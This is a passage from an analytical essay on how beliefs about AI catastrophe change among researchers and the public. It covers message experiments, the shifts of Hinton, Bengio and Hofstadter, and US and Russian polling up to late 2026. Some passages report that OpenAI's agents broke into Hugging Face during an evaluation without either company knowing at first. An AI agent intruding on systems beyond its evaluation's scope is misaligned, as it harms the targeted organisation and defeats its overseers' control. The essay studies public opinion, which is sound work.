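Beliefs and worry appear to change more easily than policy views. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, people became more worried about unemployment without wanting the government to do more about it. They may have doubted that a basic income or retraining would help, or already had settled political views about such policies. At Harvard, the share of the audience who *strongly* agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but agreeing with a statement requires no commitment, and few had disagreed to begin with.

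None of the four studies varied how capable AI is while keeping the date and the harm the same. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about benefits come closest, since they describe useful things AI can do. But those headlines differ from the existential ones in both the abilities and the consequences they describe, so comparing them cannot show how ability alone affects people's fear.

### Demonstrations of ability

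Some people who worry about AI think a convincing enough demonstration would change sceptics' minds. One of them compares sceptics to a person who has never seen a gun. That person may understand the chemistry and still laugh at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt anyone, until someone shoots an apple out of their hand.

Comparing an AI demonstration to shooting an apple works best for people who doubt that AI has a particular ability. Shooting the apple shows almost all of a gun's danger, because anyone can see what the bullet would do to a person. But an AI that finds a flaw in a bank's software shows only one ability that a catastrophe might require, and doesn't show whether people could stop it.

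Two experiments published in 2026 address related questions. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* randomly showed each participant one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary AI tool, with or without a description of how the tool failed. Participants who saw no failure had to say what could go wrong and how likely it was. The experiment tested whether people can anticipate ordinary failures, so it doesn't show whether seeing an AI do something impressive makes them fear catastrophe.

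The other, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), tests whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. Participants gave their opinions, read a randomly assigned briefing about the risks of one of two types of AI, and then gave their opinions again. This design can show whose views changed and whether the wording caused the change. However, the experiment varied only the description of AI and the type of system, and not a demonstration of what the system can do.

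There seems to be no 2026 experiment yet that shows people a real AI ability and then measures their fear of catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory, which surveys public awareness of existential risk, suggests that faster AI progress and the incidents of summer 2026 may have raised awareness. This is a guess about what caused the trend, and there is no comparison group to test it.

As with Menon and Zhang's forecasts, a null result from a demonstration would mean little unless the demonstration had changed what viewers believed. It might not change their beliefs if, for example, they suspected that a company had staged its video of an AI hacking a computer.

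### How long the effects last

None of the message experiments appears to have questioned the same people again weeks later. The Harvard audience answered just after the event, when the arguments were fresh and the speaker was still nearby. The Forecasting Research Institute did question its college graduates again, but in a different format, so their new answers don't show how stable the old ones were.

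An effect's importance depends greatly on how fast it fades. If the six-point rise at Harvard halved every week, less than half a point would remain after four weeks. If it lasted, a few more talks might change the audience's views considerably. Neither assumption has data to support it. Newcomers changed their views the most, but they may also have the least knowledge to defend their new opinion when someone challenges it. However, their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

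People outside an experiment also hear more than one message. A reader who becomes more worried after five headlines about extinction may see an article the next day that calls the danger science fiction. If the survey of 570 people is a good guide, the two together could leave them no more worried than before, or even less. Repeated warnings could instead make people increasingly worried over months. To find out, researchers would have to send people different news about AI for several weeks and question them again after it stopped.

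### Who runs the tests

Several people who ran these studies want the public to respond to AI in a particular way. Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, co-wrote the book it was based on and the report on its effect. The results are still informative, because he and Kestin published the full figures for each group, including the experts who became less worried. But the study had no control group or second survey a month later, which someone with no stake in the outcome might have added.

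Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to perform badly. But they did have a strategy to defend, that of winning support for regulation through everyday worries about jobs and children. They expect this to create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks, but the message test provides no evidence on whether it would. Parents who fear chatbots, for example, may want age limits, which would do very little to stop a superintelligence.

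Having a stake in the results can affect what researchers choose to measure as well as what they find. Campaigners need to know which message people prefer, and an author who thinks humanity is in danger wants to know whether readers now agree. Neither has much reason to ask whether people's estimates have become more accurate, and nobody can check that for estimates of extinction risk.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are harder to attribute to their sympathies, because they registered their hypotheses before collecting the data and published the data and code. In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a writer worried about existential risk objects to Hoes's description of such fears as "sci-fi doom" but welcomes the finding, reasoning that any bias Hoes had would have pushed the result the other way.

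People can still choose which half of a result to emphasise. That reaction stressed that warnings about extinction do not distract from present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* instead emphasised that people find present risks more alarming. Both descriptions are accurate. Gilardi said that public debate should not be "either-or".

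## Changes of mind after new AI systems and incidents

Outside experiments, some people have changed their minds about the danger after encountering real AI systems and incidents. A few prominent researchers have explained why they changed theirs. The best evidence about the public comes from polls that have repeated the same question for several years.

### Three researchers in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind today's language models, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or further. Days later he wrote that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

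Hinton gave two main reasons in interviews that month. First, Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he took as a sign of understanding. Second, he said the largest language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. Copies of a digital model can also share what they learn almost instantly. He concluded that computers might learn better than brains do.

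In 2015 he told the New Yorker that he expected such AI no sooner than 2070, but also that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He therefore probably already saw a high risk of catastrophe if such AI were built, like Ben in the invented example of Ana and Ben, and an earlier date was enough to frighten him.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has said that he knew the arguments about losing control of AI but thought the danger was far off. ChatGPT's command of language changed his mind over the winter of 2022–23. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he and others had thought was decades or centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

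Bengio had set out his other premises that May in an essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He argued that the brain is a biological machine, so computers can in principle match it, and that they can also work faster and share knowledge more easily. An AI that surpassed people and had goals that conflicted with theirs would be dangerous, he wrote, and someone might build one by accident or on purpose. ChatGPT did little to support any of these premises and mainly made the danger seem closer.

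In August 2023, Bengio wrote about the psychological barriers to accepting this conclusion. Researchers who accept it have to question their role, the value of their work and their self-worth. Most people want to believe that they are good and that their work benefits others, and belonging to a group makes it harder to question its beliefs.

Bengio is in effect describing desirability bias, which he believes affected his own thinking. His account does not show that researchers who remain sceptical, such as LeCun, are biased, and their arguments may be right whatever their motives. Bengio may also face the opposite pressure now, since it would be awkward to retract a public warning of catastrophe.

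In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, dismissed language models in The Economist. He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and the model gave a date. Hofstadter thought such answers revealed how empty it was.

A year later, he said on a podcast that AI progress had made some of his core beliefs collapse. He had thought that deep thinking required loops, in which a system keeps feeding its own activity back into itself. GPT-4 amazed him because signals pass through its network in only one direction.

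Hofstadter's fear was also different from Hinton's and Bengio's. He expected AI to become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches, and to make humanity a minor phenomenon by comparison. That could happen without anyone dying. He had long believed that the depth of the human mind makes people special, so a fairly simple machine that matched it would diminish them even if it were harmless.

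### What personal accounts can show

Hinton's and Bengio's accounts fit the idea that a new AI ability raises concern mainly in people who already think very capable AI would be dangerous. For Hofstadter, the ability mattered because of what it implied about people. These accounts cannot show how common such changes of mind are, because people who try the same systems and keep their old opinion have little reason to write about it.

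People may also misremember how their views changed. Someone who is now afraid may remember one turning point and forget years of unease. Statements from before the change are more reliable, and Hinton's from 2015 and Hofstadter's from 2022 confirm that both had doubted AI would soon match people. However, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in a 2019 book how Hofstadter told Google engineers in 2014 that AI terrified him, so his change of mind was less sudden than his 2023 interview suggests.

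These accounts also cannot isolate the effect of an AI ability, because Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter may each have reacted partly to the others' alarm. Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in advanced AI development, and Hinton's departure from Google was major news weeks before Hofstadter's interview. If they had written down estimates of both timelines and conditional risk before and after trying a new model, it would be clearer which belief had changed.

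### American concern since 2021

Our World in Data notes that few polls about AI are comparable over many years. One of the most useful series comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
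|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do, but the later questions did not. The change probably made little difference, because the answers in 2021 and 2022 were very similar.

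OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before the second survey. Concern had hardly changed since the year before, but many respondents would not yet have tried the chatbot. By the following August, the share who were more concerned than excited had risen by 14 points. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, so most of the change came from people who previously had mixed feelings.

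Average concern then stayed almost the same for three years, even though AI became much more capable and people gained more experience with it. Tynes writes in *Pew*, a news report on the surveys, that the share of American adults who used chatbots rose from about a third to about half in the two years to 2026.

The share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Overall concern rose by only one point over the same period. Expecting job losses is only partly a belief about AI capabilities, because it also depends on what people think employers will do with AI.

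Young adults have also become more concerned, even though the average has been stable. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. Tynes reports that the figure was 31% in 2021 and 47% in 2025. People under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so their eight-point rise in the last year could account for most of the two-point rise in the whole population.

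Young adults use AI more than older people do, so the trend suggests that familiarity does not always reassure people. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has also risen, from 61% in 2024 to 73%. Trust may matter too. Gallup (2026) found that 20% of people aged 18 to 29 trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier.

### Fear of extinction from 2023 to 2025

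Pew's question is about daily life, so a person could be more concerned than excited because of deepfakes or job losses. YouGov has repeatedly asked about extinction. Its question in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) continues "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

On 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned about catastrophic AI risk. That November, YouGov found that 43% of 1,989 adults were. MarketingProfs reports 36% among 1,110 adults surveyed between 27 November and 3 December 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

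Concern about extinction therefore fell by ten points over 20 months in which AI made rapid progress. With samples of this size, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The first poll took place less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, when the idea of dangerous AI was new to many people, and some of their initial alarm may have worn off. The length of the survey may also have mattered, because in April 2023 YouGov asked about extinction in a poll of only three questions, and respondents may answer differently in a longer one.

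A comment in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* criticises the question as ambiguous. Some people may base their answer on how likely they think extinction is, and others on how terrible it would be. This makes any single percentage hard to interpret, but it matters less for the trend if people read the question the same way each time.

Other series also reached a low point and then rose. In repeated questions from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of workers concerned that AI might make their job obsolete fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, according to YouGov.

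But fears about AI did not all rise together. Between March and June 2025, YouGov found that concern about extinction increased while fewer people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

Twice as many Americans now consider computers more intelligent than people as did in 2022, according to a YouGov (2026) headline, which is the most direct evidence about capability beliefs. So belief in machine intelligence and concern about AI have both risen since 2022. But almost all of the rise in Pew's measure of concern had happened by August 2023, and YouGov's measure of concern about extinction was no higher in June 2025 than in April 2023.

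### Polls after the events of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Neither company knew at first that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and the public learned of it over the summer.

Warnings from inside the AI industry followed in September. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, then said the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was more than 10%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,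 endorsed the call.

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, within days of Amodei's essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

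CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. Respondents mostly wanted AI development to slow down but not stop, because they thought the United States needed AI to compete and expected it to produce medical and scientific breakthroughs.

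A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September found the same order of worries. When respondents had to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. The poll also found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with about half of that group very concerned and half somewhat concerned.

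The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March. The margin of error was three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is about four points, so the rise could be due to chance.

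In an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stayed under human control.

Between 9 and 13 October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from Ipsos's randomly recruited panel. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results for several dangers, though the pollsters may have asked only half the sample about some of them. While 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Many people can therefore believe that AI has a dangerous ability without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

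The research company Russian Field surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online on 3–6 November. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% said fears of AI escaping human control were definitely justified, 41% said they were somewhat justified, and 31% thought them exaggerated. Russians over 60 were the most likely to call these fears justified (68%, compared with 49% of those under 30). In the United States, younger people are more negative about AI than older people, but the American questions were broader, which could explain part of the contrast.

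### Why these polls do not form one trend

Someone who wanted to know whether Americans had become more afraid of extinction could easily put together the following table.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
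| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction because of AI | 33% |

(WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports the first result and SmarterArticles the second.)

Differences between the questions explain much of the table's apparent trend, in which fear fell sharply by 2025, surged in September 2026 and halved within weeks. A person who gives extinction a 2% chance can agree that AI could someday threaten humanity and be concerned about it, but would hardly call extinction likely. The same person might call the risk "moderate" because the stakes are so high, or "very small" because the probability is low.

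The ABC and Politico results look much closer when the cut-offs are similar. In the Politico poll, 37% called the risk "significant" or destruction "almost certain", while 33% saw a high risk in the ABC poll. The phrases are still not equivalent, so the four-point difference does not show that fear declined.

Comparisons between parties have the same problem. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly equal answers in August 2023, but in October 2026 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The parties may have moved apart, especially since President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, or they may always have agreed that the risk exists but differed about whether it is high.

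Small changes in a question's tense can also make surveys hard to compare. In June 2025, 47% of Americans told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative. When YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 43% said the effects had been negative. People who expect the harm to come later could have given both answers, so the lower figure is not evidence that opinion improved.

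### Ability, misbehaviour, alarm and news coverage

Pew measured a large rise in concern between its December 2022 and August 2023 surveys. During that time, Americans could try ChatGPT and GPT-4, read about the open letter and hear Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe. Any of these could have made people more concerned, and no group of Americans experienced one without the others.

In the later surveys, average concern stayed near 50% even though AI systems kept improving after August 2023. This makes it less likely that people simply worry more as AI improves. People may not have noticed the improvements or may have expected them. New abilities could also have pleased as many people as they frightened. A first encounter with a fluent chatbot might change someone's mind more than later encounters with better ones.

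In the Hugging Face break-in, an AI showed impressive skills and also misbehaved. Quinnipiac asked Americans both before and after the break-in whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% said it would do more harm, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed since March. Neither the break-in nor the warnings seem to have changed this belief much. Fear of a catastrophe may still have risen, because a person can worry about rogue agents without expecting AI to harm their own daily life.

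If the Reuters/Ipsos rise between August and September was real, its timing fits the warnings better than the break-in, which was already in the news by August. But OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on the break-in in late August, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two. The break-in could also have made the warnings more credible, in which case neither would have had the same effect alone.

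According to The Straits Times, 69% of people had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People who see the warnings as marketing have little reason to change their risk estimates after hearing one from a chief executive. They might take a researcher's resignation more seriously, since the researcher gives up a job, but the reported results cover only warnings from leaders.

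News coverage is hard to separate from other causes, because most people learn about AI's abilities and failures from the news. Coverage also affects when pollsters ask about AI. Politico, CBS and Reuters ran their polls within about a week of Amodei's essay, when the subject was prominent, and some of the fear they recorded may have been temporary. General hostility to AI can also rise for other reasons. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are distinct, even though both count against AI in a broad question about whether it is good for society.

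A survey already under way on 8 September would help isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation. Researchers could compare people who answered just before the news with those who answered just after it. Both groups would have used the same AI systems and heard about the same break-in. But they would also need to be similar in other ways, and people who answer a survey promptly often differ from those who need several reminders.

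### Following the same people

Separate polls show only the net change in opinion. Suppose the share of people with a negative view of AI really did rise from 36% to 39%. Three people in every hundred may have become negative while everyone else kept their opinion, or 20 may have become negative while 17 stopped being negative. Two separate polls would show the same rise in both cases, even though news had little effect in the first and large effects in opposite directions in the second.

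A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can distinguish these cases. Unlike the Sentience Institute's surveys, it can also show whether the people who came to expect more of AI are the ones who became more afraid. Pew may be able to do some of this already, because it draws all respondents to its AI surveys from its American Trends Panel. If enough members answered in both 2024 and 2026, Pew could check whether those who newly expected job losses also became more concerned.

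To study views on catastrophic risk, researchers would have to ask people in each survey round about their timelines, conditional risk estimates and worry, as well as which systems they had used and which incidents and warnings they had heard about. Researchers could then distinguish someone whose timeline shortened after trying a new model from someone whose conditional risk estimate rose after the Hugging Face break-in.

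Even a panel survey would not fully establish why people changed their minds, because people choose which news to follow and which AI systems to try. Repeated questions could also make members pay more attention to AI, and those who lose interest may drop out. A fresh sample in each round would help researchers detect both problems. The first round has to come before the next major incident, because people's memories of their earlier beliefs are less reliable than answers recorded at the time.
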